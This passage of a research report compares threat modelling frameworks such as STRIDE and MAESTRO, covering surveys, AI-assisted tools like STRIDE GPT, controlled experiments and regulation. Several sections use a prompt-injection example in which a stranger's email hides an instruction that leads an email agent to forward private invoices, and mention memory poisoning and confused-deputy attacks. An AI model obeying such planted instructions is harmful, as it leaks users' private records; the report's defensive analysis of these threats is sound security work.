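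Experts depart from the written methods too. For *An Investigation of Security Expert Threat Modeling Practices for Medical Devices* (2024), Ronald Thompson and colleagues asked 12 specialists to think of threats to two devices. The specialists switched strategies repeatedly instead of working through a list in order, and often reasoned from how a patient or doctor would use the device. Regulators expect medical device manufacturers to model threats, so these specialists had a strong reason to be methodical.

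Much less is known about small teams and volunteers. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Investigating Threat Modeling Practices in Open-Source Software Projects* because little evidence existed on whether such developers use any established methods.

### Does STRIDE have 88% of users or a third?

The newest survey with shares by method is Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, which drew on more than 60 organisations. It reports that STRIDE's share was 88% and that most companies blended STRIDE with elements of at least three other methods. However, Threat Modeling Connect's *Do you use STRIDE (like most of us do)?*, a forum post about the same survey, reports that about a third of respondents use STRIDE and a fifth use the Four Question Framework.

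The two figures may answer different questions. Shostack + Friends Blog describes the 88% as respondents who selected STRIDE "as a part of their company strategy", which suggests that they could select several methods. If so, the third could be STRIDE's share of all selections. The arithmetic would then be:

average number of methods per respondent = 88% / 33% ≈ 2.7

This is only just compatible with most companies using four or more methods. If slightly over half of respondents picked four and the rest picked one, the average would be about 2.5. In that case, roughly half of the organisations would use the Four Question Framework. Alternatively, the third could be the respondents who use STRIDE as their main method. Threat Modeling Connect has not reconciled the figures. Anyone who quotes the 88% should say that it means "uses STRIDE for something".

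The sample also probably leans towards enthusiasts. Threat Modeling Connect is a community for people interested in threat modelling, and casual practitioners probably gave up on its survey, which had more than 50 questions and took about an hour. In *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*, the community calls the study "vendor-independent", and two of its members wrote it. But the software vendor IriusRisk supports the community and hosts the report. IriusRisk has little to gain from inflating the STRIDE figure, since it sells support for several methods.

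Two other recent surveys come from vendors. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports that 68% of its respondents model threats while gathering requirements, but under half do so formally for every release. ThreatModeler's *From Prompt to Proof* (2026) uses a survey of 250 respondents that Hanover Research carried out in March 2026. In it, 93.6% said they used a purchased threat modelling platform, and 72.4% also used manual methods such as spreadsheets. The 93.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the Dutch interviews, in which most teams used a whiteboard or a free drawing tool. ThreatModeler sells such a platform and does not explain how Hanover found its respondents, so the sample may consist largely of likely buyers. The published results do not give the share of respondents who used each method.

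### How people adapt STRIDE

The replies to the forum post show what "using STRIDE" can mean. They are anecdotes from enthusiasts, but they are specific.

- One team uses STRIDE per element but changes the order of the letters, because the usual order makes sense only as a word.
- Another practitioner begins by looking for one threat in each category, which is enough for a quick first model. If a threat could go under two headings, this person picks one and moves on. The same person has also turned recurring threats into a yes-or-no questionnaire, and uses STRIDE or a diagram only if the answers suggest a closer look.
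- A third leaves denial of service to the infrastructure team and deals with repudiation by checking that logs exist. That leaves "STIE", so this person drops the mnemonic and talks to developers about confidentiality, integrity, authentication and authorisation.
- A fourth uses a STRIDE category to start a discussion, then searches CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, for more detailed threats.

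The third practitioner now works from the security properties behind STRIDE and no longer uses the letters, but might well have ticked "STRIDE" in the survey. No study has counted how many people follow the method as written, adapt it or use no named method. The interviews and the forum suggest that adaptation is normal, at least among people who threat model often.

Another contributor was worried by job interviews in which apparently senior security engineers knew no approach except STRIDE. The contributor thought the available tools kept people from moving beyond it.

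### What companies do about AI systems

Researchers studying AI security practice have mostly asked which attacks people face, not which framework they use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more information than a real one would. The paper uses "threat model" in a different sense from this report, to mean a description of the attacker. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because AI agents have since changed what an attacker can reach. No later survey seems to report what share of people who assess AI systems use each framework.

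The best evidence is therefore what individual companies publish. AWS explains how its product teams, each helped by a colleague called a Security Guardian, write the threat models for generative AI that its security reviews require. The teams write each threat as a sentence in a fixed form, which gives the threat's source, what that source needs, what it can do, the result and the assets harmed. For the email assistant, one might be: "A stranger who knows the user's address can hide an instruction in an email, which leads the agent to forward invoices, harming the confidentiality of the user's records." These threats then determine what penetration testers attack and which automated tests run whenever the code changes.

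STRIDE is optional in this process. Threat Composer, AWS's free tool for recording threats, lets people label each threat, and the labels customers add most often are a priority and a STRIDE category. These customers use STRIDE to classify threats, whether or not it helped to find them.

AWS is inconsistent about which framework comes first. Its *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* tells teams to decide how much freedom the model will have, settle where the system checks identity and permissions, and align their process with ATLAS and the OWASP list. STRIDE is therefore optional for AWS's own engineers, but AWS (2026) announced in June that its Security Agent, an AI product then in public preview, uses a customer's design documents or source code to produce a threat model covering all six STRIDE categories.

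Microsoft has moved the other way, and now refers teams that build agents to OWASP's threats.

AWS engineers have also combined the two kinds of framework in a single tool. Li (2025) presented Threat Designer, which runs on AWS and analyses a system in five automated steps. It uses STRIDE to identify conventional threats and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to identify those specific to language models. It then suggests defences and lets users ask a chatbot about the results.

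### From a description to a threat model

STRIDE GPT, a free program that uses a language model to write threat models, combines STRIDE, MAESTRO and several catalogues. Matthew Adams, a security specialist at the bank Citi, created it soon after ChatGPT appeared. He told SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, that he had sat through too many half-day workshops that began with a blank sheet of paper. He chose STRIDE because it was well known and people without security training could understand it.

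In the simplest version, the user describes an application and states its type, how users log in and whether it is connected to the internet. The program puts these details into a prompt, and the model usually returns two or three threats for each STRIDE category, or 12 to 18 in all. The user can then ask for defences, attack trees, risk scores and test cases.

Adams has since added the other frameworks, each for a different job. *STRIDE GPT*, the program's documentation, describes how they fit together.

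| Framework | What it contributes to the threat model |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | The six categories that organise the threats |
| MAESTRO | The idea of recognising common agent designs, and of tracing attacks from one part of the system to another |
| OWASP's two Top 10s | Risks specific to language models and agents |
| ATLAS and ATT&CK | Numbered attack techniques that other tools and teams recognise |
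| DREAD | Optional risk scores |

The program looks for six features of AI systems: document retrieval, several agents, code execution, outside tools, lasting memory and autonomous operation. Each has its own threats. The email assistant has outside tools and lasting memory, so its threats would probably include a poisoned memory and a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its legitimate access. The agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction fits that description.

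In the finished report, this attack might have three labels: a STRIDE category, OWASP's code for agent goal hijack (ASI01) and ATLAS's number for prompt injection (AML.T0051). STRIDE GPT maps each risk on OWASP's agentic list to a STRIDE category. The mapping gives the team a category for the attack, but they may never notice that it partly fits all six.

The program can also analyse source code without a description. It works in stages:

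1. a planning model looks at a sample of the files and divides the code into subsystems;
2. an agent explores each subsystem and records threats, quoting the code that each one comes from;
3. a final pass looks for threats that involve several subsystems;
4. the program draws a data flow diagram and writes the report.

Language models sometimes invent plausible references, and the program has several features meant to prevent this. It gives the model reference cards with the real ATLAS and ATT&CK entries and tells it to use no others. It builds the cards from MITRE's files, so their accuracy depends on how recently somebody refreshed them. Since version 0.20, it has also checked every quoted piece of code against the file on disk, which confirms that the code exists but not that it is dangerous.

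The same release fixed a more worrying fault, which was that the program could report an incomplete analysis as complete. It did so on crAPI, an OWASP practice application with deliberate flaws, after the planner left out two of the six services. A subsystem whose analysis had crashed also looked the same as one with no threats. People make such omissions too, but a team that draws its own diagram may notice that a third of the system is missing. The web version now lets the user correct the diagram before the model looks for threats, so the user's effort goes into the question "What are we working on?"

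### Why companies automate

Companies that build their own tools mostly say they do so because they have too few security specialists for the number of teams. The Dutch participants had described this problem in 2022 and 2023. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* says that manual threat models alone would have caused bottlenecks as the company grew. Twilio's conference session *Beyond the checklist* introduces an in-house assistant that teams can use as soon as they start designing. JPMorganChase's *Revolutionizing Threat Modeling with AI* (2025) describes a "co-pilot" that helps engineers find threats earlier. Shostack's September/October *Appsec roundup* (2026) recommends the security review system at the broker Robinhood for its lessons.

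One of the largest examples of automation comes from the travel company TUI. The November edition of *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) points to an account by Amazon and TUI staff of how TUI extends threat modelling to more than 100 teams with Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. Shostack found many of the design decisions interesting, although much of the detail was specific to TUI's system. The number of teams reflects how widely TUI aims to use threat modelling, not how many threats the teams found or fixed. Shostack's summary does not name a method, so the case is evidence for automation but not for STRIDE.

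Adams estimated that a reasonable threat model of a typical company application takes 20 to 25 hours by hand and that STRIDE GPT can cut this by at least 75%, to about five or six hours, including about half a day to check the output. These figures are the developer's estimates, not measurements. They leave out the hours other people spend in meetings, which may provide much of the benefit.

### Can people judge what the model writes?

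In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* (Shostack + Friends Blog), Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon. He worries mainly about readers, because judging a threat model takes some skill in threat modelling, and the people most likely to rely on a tool are those who lack it. Language models' confident tone makes their mistakes persuasive, and the tedious length of their answers makes people stop reading. Small changes in wording that mean nothing to a person can also change a model's answer considerably. He thinks a company needs a set of test cases to detect this, and building one is expensive.

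He accepts that a language model might improve on the alternative, which is often no analysis or one by people with no training. He disclosed in the post that he advises IriusRisk, which sells AI assistants for threat modelling. His firm now also teaches threat modelling with AI. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) describes a four-day course at the Black Hat security conference in which students learn the fundamentals before they add AI.

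Adams responded to complaints about inconsistent output by saying that people are inconsistent too and sometimes miss things on a bad day. He knew of teams that had run STRIDE GPT and found valid threats missing from their earlier threat models. He agreed that the output needs judgement. When his interviewer described to the program a small hobby project that already used single sign-on, it recommended adding multi-factor authentication, which she considered excessive. This is a standard defence, but the model had no information about how much risk she was willing to accept. It can also misinterpret a company's jargon, such as "vault", which could mean either of two commercial products for storing secrets or a physical strongroom.

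Practitioners seem to share these doubts. In ThreatModeler's survey, 32% trusted AI-assisted threat modelling a lot or completely and 53% trusted it somewhat. For safety-critical or regulated applications, the share with high trust fell to 17%. About half of the organisations already using AI with manual or home-made methods said the output still needed too much human checking. ThreatModeler sells a product that competes with general chatbots, and it concludes that chatbots are not enough. The low trust figures are still credible, because a vendor promoting AI-assisted products would prefer higher ones.

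Automation may also remove the discussion from threat modelling. Dutch participants valued this discussion more than the document, because developers learned to think about what could go wrong. AWS likewise calls threat modelling "fundamentally a human activity". If a program writes the threat model and nobody discusses it, developers miss that chance to learn. The quality of the document can be tested in controlled experiments, which have compared both frameworks and language models.

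### Does automation entrench STRIDE?

Nobody appears to have measured how automation affects the choice of framework, so the answer has to be inferred from how the tools work.

Automated tools may entrench STRIDE by making it the default. STRIDE GPT, Threat Designer and AWS's Security Agent all produce STRIDE categories, so people who use them get STRIDE without choosing it. Microsoft's free tool had the same indirect network effect after 2008. Language models probably strengthen this effect. Adams says that STRIDE GPT relies on the security knowledge in its model's training data. That data must contain far more about STRIDE, which dates from 1999, than about PHANTOM-B, which appeared in July 2026. STRIDE GPT also still offers DREAD years after Microsoft dropped it, which shows how long a familiar method can last.

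However, people do not have to remember a framework if a program applies it for them. When the SE Radio host asked Adams to list what STRIDE stands for, he forgot information disclosure and elevation of privilege. This was a slip in a live conversation, but it also shows that a person can get a full STRIDE analysis from a tool without remembering what every letter stands for. A short, memorable name helped STRIDE when engineers had two hours of training. It matters much less for a program, which can apply MAESTRO's 50 threats as easily as STRIDE's six categories. Tools do not have to use STRIDE either. TITO sorts its findings by MAESTRO layer, and IriusRisk's software supports both frameworks.

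The history of STRIDE GPT fits both arguments. In three successive releases, Adams added two OWASP lists, MAESTRO's patterns, ATLAS and ATT&CK. The catalogues are now separate reference files, so adding or replacing one is fairly easy and doesn't disturb the rest of the report. The threats stayed in STRIDE's six categories throughout. Changing those categories would affect every template, stored threat model and chart that uses them.

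How much work it would take to switch frameworks depends on what an organisation has already built. In the Threat Modeling Connect survey, 52% of respondents said they did not report regularly to management, and only 25% had a dashboard for their threat models. Most organisations may therefore have little to convert and could switch more easily than STRIDE's popularity suggests, though they may have no reason to.

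Automation will probably preserve STRIDE as a set of labels while fewer people use it as a method. STRIDE was originally valuable because it made a team ask six questions about its own design. A program that sorts its findings under six headings produces a similar-looking document even if nobody on the team has asked those questions. Researchers could test how much defaults influence the choice of framework by giving users a tool that supports several and changing the default. If most users accept whatever they are given, STRIDE's position depends on a few software suppliers, who could change it in a single release. Surveys will also need a question that distinguishes using the method from using the labels, because an organisation whose software prints STRIDE categories can truthfully answer that it uses STRIDE.

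## Does the choice of framework change what an assessment finds?

The choice of framework probably changes what an assessment finds, but nobody has shown by how much. Researchers have measured how well people find threats with STRIDE and have compared several variants of it, but there seems to be no published experiment in which similar teams used STRIDE, MAESTRO and PHANTOM-B on the same system. Results also vary so much between teams using the same method that an effect of the method is hard to detect.

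### How many threats do people miss with STRIDE?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) reported the earliest measurements in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They taught STRIDE per element to 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system that a newspaper publisher would use to produce and sell digital editions. Each team spent an average of 25 hours, about half of it writing up the threats.

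Two of the researchers graded the reports using two measures:

precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported / all threats the team should have reported

Precision falls when a team reports threats that are not real, and recall falls when it overlooks real ones.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Overlooked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
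| Team with the highest recall | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Team with the lowest recall | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

On average, about one reported threat in five was wrong, and the teams overlooked nearly two thirds of the threats they should have found. They identified 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing up. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

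The recall figure depends on which threats the teams were expected to report. Scandariato and colleagues used the threat trees in Microsoft's SDL book, which the students also had. The grading was fairly generous, because a team needed only one example of each applicable threat, not every place in the diagram where it could occur. But a real threat that was missing from the trees could not count as correct or as overlooked. The study therefore measures how thoroughly people apply STRIDE's checklist and cannot show how much the checklist leaves out.

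In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with controls on who could log in and what they could do. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, close to the earlier results, although the teams worked more slowly. These students had also written requirements for authentication and authorisation before they used STRIDE, and all four teams had assumed that some form of authentication existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious log-ins. This is some evidence that STRIDE changes what people notice, though by then the students had also spent more time thinking about the system.

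Students are a reasonable stand-in for the beginners STRIDE per element was designed for. These students had seven and a half hours of lectures, far more than the two hours of training typical at Microsoft, so ordinary engineers might do worse. The results are much weaker evidence about specialists. Because every team used STRIDE, the results also cannot show whether another method, or no method, would have worked better.

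### Two ways of applying STRIDE

In STRIDE per interaction, an analyst considers two parts of a system together with the data flow between them, rather than each element alone. This might help the analyst find attacks that depend on how parts combine. Shostack warns in his textbook that the variant is "too complex to use without a reference chart handy".

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the two STRIDE variants on 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home-monitoring system. Nearly all of them worked in pairs.

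| Average per team | Per element, 2018 | Per interaction, 2018 | Per element, 2022 | Per interaction, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

STRIDE per element did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The 2022 teams found fewer threats overall, probably because they were smaller and had about half as much time.

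The experiment was too small to show either that one STRIDE variant is better or that the two are equally good. Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence, which they defined as a gap of no more than 0.5 correct threats per hour and five percentage points of precision, but the results did not establish it. Only 22 teams took part, and their precision ranged from 0 to 0.87. One team reported 63 incorrect threats. Given the published averages and spreads, the true difference in precision could be anything from about 21 points in favour of STRIDE per element to 27 points in favour of STRIDE per interaction.

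The 2022 experiment did not measure recall, which matters more to anyone worried about missing an attack. Mbaka and Tuma report that the 2018 experiment found a significant difference in recall, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that it did not. Katja Tuma is an author of all three papers.

Claims about other methods are no better supported. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment by Katsiaryna Labunets and colleagues in which a visual method called CORAS helped people find more threats than a text-based one. When researchers repeated the experiment, the threats found with the two methods were statistically equivalent in quality. Dhillon, a practitioner, cited 30 industrial projects and reported that a library of 35 diagram patterns was as effective as STRIDE and quicker to use, but Scandariato and colleagues say he offered no supporting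 data.

### Looking for important threats first

The best evidence that changing the method can change the findings comes from eSTRIDE, a variant of STRIDE in which the team marks the most important assets on the diagram before looking for threats. The team then follows those assets through the system and skips the STRIDE categories that do not endanger them. In one of the systems tested, a driver updates a truck's software from a phone. The team might decide that the update's integrity is critical but its confidentiality is not, and so skip information disclosure.

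The extended version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared eSTRIDE with STRIDE per element at two automotive companies. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system. Company A makes trucks and buses, and most of its participants had security training. Company B works on autonomous driving, and its participants were security novices.

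| | A, STRIDE | A, eSTRIDE | B, STRIDE | B, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats but did not find more threats per hour. The two teams at company A had only six correct threats in common, or 32% of all the correct threats that either team found. The two at company B had 14 in common, or 24%. Tuma and colleagues conclude that the techniques seem to lead people to different threats.

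The small overlap is weak evidence for this, because two teams using the same method might not overlap much either. Suppose that each team finds 36% of the threats, the average recall in the student study, and that what one team finds does not depend on what the other finds. The share of their combined findings that both teams report would be:

0.36² / (1 − 0.64²) ≈ 22%

In practice, some threats are easier to spot than others, which would raise the figure. Even so, an overlap of a quarter to a third is unsurprising, whether or not the teams used different methods.

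The result for high-priority threats is more persuasive, since it appeared at both companies and is what eSTRIDE was designed to achieve. But each company had only one team per technique, so the result could be due to a stronger team rather than the technique. The researchers who ran the comparison had also invented eSTRIDE, and they assigned the priorities, though they checked the less clear-cut ones with the companies. At company A, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and took more than an hour longer.

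Grading rules can also change the result. The STRIDE team at company A described some threats vaguely, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In the 2019 version of the study, which covered only company A, the researchers set aside 15 of the team's threats as too vague to assess, so its precision (the share of assessed threats that were correct) was 1. In the 2021 version, they counted 15 threats as incorrect, most of them for vagueness, and precision fell to 0.4.

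### Three AI methods on one email system

None of these experiments involved a language model. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods designed for generative AI by applying them to the email-processing system they had diagrammed at a small German company.

They chose the methods through a literature search in June 2025, using Scopus, a database of academic publications. The search returned 337 papers. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and full texts to eight. Both of Mauri and Damiani's papers on STRIDE-AI were among the eight, but the researchers left them out because they were designed for older kinds of machine learning. They kept three methods, all published in 2024:

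- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE threats for a system's data, model, environment and processes;
- ADMIn, which lists attacks on data sets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

The study searched only academic work, so it did not consider MAESTRO, which came out as a blog post, or OWASP's lists for agents. It therefore compares three academic methods rather than the frameworks that practitioners are most likely to hear about.

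The researchers themselves applied each method to the parts of the system that use generative AI. They then compared the resulting threats with the 2025 OWASP list for language models to see which categories the threats covered.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
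| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method identified supply chain risks, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation, which are five of the nine categories that applied. Some of these gaps are serious for a company that relies on an outside supplier's model and sends its output to customers.

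The methods differed on only one category, prompt injection, which is an obvious risk for a system that reads strangers' emails. The AI-as-a-Service framework did not cover prompt injection. It does include "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour, and a less strict grader might have counted that as coverage. The researchers matched threats to categories conservatively and accept that their interpretation may have affected the results.

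The study did not include plain STRIDE, so it cannot show whether methods designed for AI do better than STRIDE, which they are meant to improve on. The scoring is also limited, because a method gets credit for covering a category on OWASP's list whether or not it leads to the particular flaw that an attacker would use. It gets no credit for finding a serious problem that is not on the list.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods without having applied them. They read a report that described each method, its findings and its coverage of the OWASP list, and rated statements about it on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven dimensions, including the effort needed for regular use. The developers already knew how it had scored on coverage, which may have influenced them, and they had no experience of the effort they were rating. Their comments are more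 useful than their scores. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to the system they use to track work.

### MAESTRO's threats and STRIDE GPT

An August 2026 study of Google's payments protocol for AI agents is the closest thing to a direct comparison of MAESTRO with STRIDE. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the protocol. To check the catalogue, they ran STRIDE GPT on a description of the protocol, once for each of five ways of deploying it. The description left out MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's contents. The five runs produced 124 threats.

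A language model other than the one behind STRIDE GPT then judged how well the 124 threats covered each of the 48. It counted a match as full if STRIDE GPT had identified the affected part of the system, what goes wrong, the effect and the conditions in which it happens. A partial match identified the main failure and its effect but missed or generalised some protocol-specific detail.

| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total |
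|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE GPT at least partly covered 32 of the 48 threats (66.7%), or 40% if only full matches count. It did best on authority spoofing, which is close to STRIDE's spoofing category, and worst on accountability, although STRIDE has a category for repudiation. Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 unmatched threats and concluded that all were valid and distinct from the matched ones. All 124 threats that STRIDE GPT produced matched something in the catalogue, so it found nothing that the researchers had missed.

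These figures do not show that MAESTRO finds 50% more threats than STRIDE, because the comparison used MAESTRO's own catalogue as the reference list, so MAESTRO was bound to score 100%. A fair test would score both methods against a list that neither had produced.

The two analyses also differed greatly in effort. The researchers studied the protocol closely, divided its transactions into phases and worked out which threats applied to each deployment. The STRIDE results came from five automated runs, with no human analyst to question the design or investigate further. STRIDE GPT also draws on MAESTRO and OWASP's lists, so its output may not represent plain STRIDE. The gap of 16 threats could come from the method, the language model or the difference in effort.

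Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked all 32 positive matches by hand and changed only one, from full to partial. They did not check the 16 negative verdicts by hand, so any match the judge overlooked would count against STRIDE GPT. But both analyses used the same description of the protocol's phases and security properties, which may have increased their agreement. The program ran only once per deployment, so it is unclear how much its results would vary between runs.

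Aviv and colleagues wanted to know whether their catalogue had gaps, not to rank the two methods, and their test was sensible for that purpose. It is good evidence that an automated STRIDE analysis can recover much of a specialist catalogue. They left out the official program that automates MAESTRO because it would not have been independent of the catalogue. Running that program and STRIDE GPT with the same language model, then grading both against an outside list, would be a much fairer comparison.

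### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give comparable teams the same systems and the same time, and grade them against an independent list of real failures. No comparison so far meets all these conditions.

The organisers could choose several AI products that have been in use for at least a year and give each team the design as it stood before launch. Including some ordinary software would show whether a framework for AI makes people neglect conventional threats. The organisers would assign teams to frameworks at random and have one group use no framework. None of these comparisons had such a group, which is needed to test whether either framework helps as well as which is better.

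The time limit should include training. If one framework takes an hour to learn and another takes a day, a limit on analysis time alone would leave out much of the time needed to use them. Results for specialists and beginners would need to be kept separate, since a long list of threats may help a specialist but overwhelm a beginner.

The list of failures should come from incident reports, penetration tests and bug reports made after launch. People with no stake in any framework should compile it before the teams start and describe each failure in ordinary words. For the email assistant, an entry might read, "A stranger's email made the agent forward private invoices." Teams would then get credit for finding the problem whether they called it tampering, a Layer 7 threat or LLM01.

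Such a list can measure recall but not precision, because a threat that has not yet caused a failure may still be real. Graders who do not know which framework a team used would have to judge the remaining threats, using a rule for vague entries agreed in advance. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, suggest another way to measure false alarms. Their experiment tests whether diagrams and a chatbot's advice help people to judge threats. Participants see a set of threats, half of them real and half bogus. Mbaka and Tuma tried the design on 41 students and planned to recruit practitioners next. The same exercise could show whether training in a particular framework makes people better at rejecting bogus threats.

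The test would also need far more teams than earlier experiments had. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is:

teams per framework ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The standard deviation of recall in the 2015 student study was 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in recall would therefore take about 25 teams per framework, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 100. The 2022 experiment had 12 teams in one group and 10 in the other. Having each team analyse two systems with different frameworks, in random order, would reduce the number of teams needed.

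With that many teams, researchers could also test whether teams using different frameworks overlap less in the threats they find than teams using the same one. If the overlap were about the same, a company that wanted to catch more threats could ask a second team to repeat the analysis with the same framework. If teams using different frameworks overlapped much less, using two frameworks would be worth the extra training.

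Language models could make part of this comparison practical, because a program can analyse the same design hundreds of times with each framework. That would measure how the frameworks affect the results of automated tools, which companies increasingly use to apply them, but not how a framework affects the work of a group of engineers in a meeting.

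## Do laws and formal standards require a particular framework?

None of the main laws and formal standards on software and AI security requires a named method such as STRIDE or MAESTRO. Most require or recommend some threat analysis and leave the choice of method open. A few give methods as examples, and an example in official guidance can become compulsory once a company, customer or auditor copies it into a template.

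### Medical devices, cars and ordinary software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), issued on 3 February, it recommends that manufacturers model threats throughout the design process and submit the results for review. It notes "a number of methodologies and/or combinations of methods" and asks manufacturers to explain their choice. The FDA does not name a method, but a footnote refers readers to a playbook, by MITRE and an industry partnership, that demonstrates STRIDE and other techniques using Shostack's four questions.

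The guidance is not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required". But it is backed by a statute that requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Makers may offer evidence other than a threat model, but they would have to convince reviewers who expect one.

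ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, is stricter about identifying threats. Since August 2021 it has stated that threat scenarios "shall be identified", each with the asset under threat, the security property at risk and the cause. A note suggests finding scenarios through group discussion or a systematic approach, and gives EVITA, TVRA, PASTA and STRIDE as examples. EVITA comes from research on cars and TVRA from telecommunications. Notes in ISO standards are not requirements, so a company can conform without using any of the four. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) observes that the standard presents "WHAT, not HOW".

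Car makers have a legal reason to follow ISO/SAE 21434. A United Nations regulation, R155, requires a risk assessment before authorities in Europe and many other countries approve a new type of vehicle. Grimm, Sax and colleagues (2023) attribute the industry's fast adoption of the standard to the shift towards such laws. R155 also requires manufacturers to consider every threat in a catalogue that regulators wrote themselves.

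NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of recommended practices for organisations that produce software. Version 1.1 recommends "forms of risk modeling" and gives threat modelling, attack modelling and attack surface mapping as examples, so threat modelling is only one of the options. The references NIST lists for the SSDF's tasks include the Security Development Lifecycle from Microsoft, where STRIDE originated, but NIST does not ask anyone to use STRIDE.

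NIST completed version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) in February 2022 and a supplement for AI models in July 2024. The supplement, *NIST SP 800-218A*, advises developers to include "relevant AI model-specific vulnerability and threat types" in their risk modelling. A draft update, *SSDF Version 1.2* (NIST, 2025), followed in December 2025. Its two new practices, on continuous improvement and software updates, do not introduce a threat modelling method. NIST planned to finish the update by the end of March 2026, but in May its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final.

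### The EU AI Act and its missing standard

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate job applicants, such as the CV-scoring system in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's example of prompt injection. The email assistant would probably not be high-risk.

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against:

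- poisoned training data;
- poisoned components that somebody else has already trained;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

Article 9 also requires providers to identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither article names a framework or mentions threat modelling, but a provider could hardly choose suitable measures without doing something like it.

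Some promoters of frameworks treat the Act as a reason to adopt them. The 2026 paper on *STRIDE-AI* argues that the Act "now mandates rigorous risk assessments" and so creates a "compliance imperative for structured auditing". When the paper appeared in May, the requirements for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

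The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the supporting standards were late. One of these is prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose another approach, but they must show that it is adequate. If the final text of prEN 18282 required a particular method, that method would be close to compulsory for high-risk AI in Europe. The standard's wording could therefore affect the adoption of STRIDE and rival frameworks more than the wording of Article 15 does.

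### ETSI, ISO and NIST on AI

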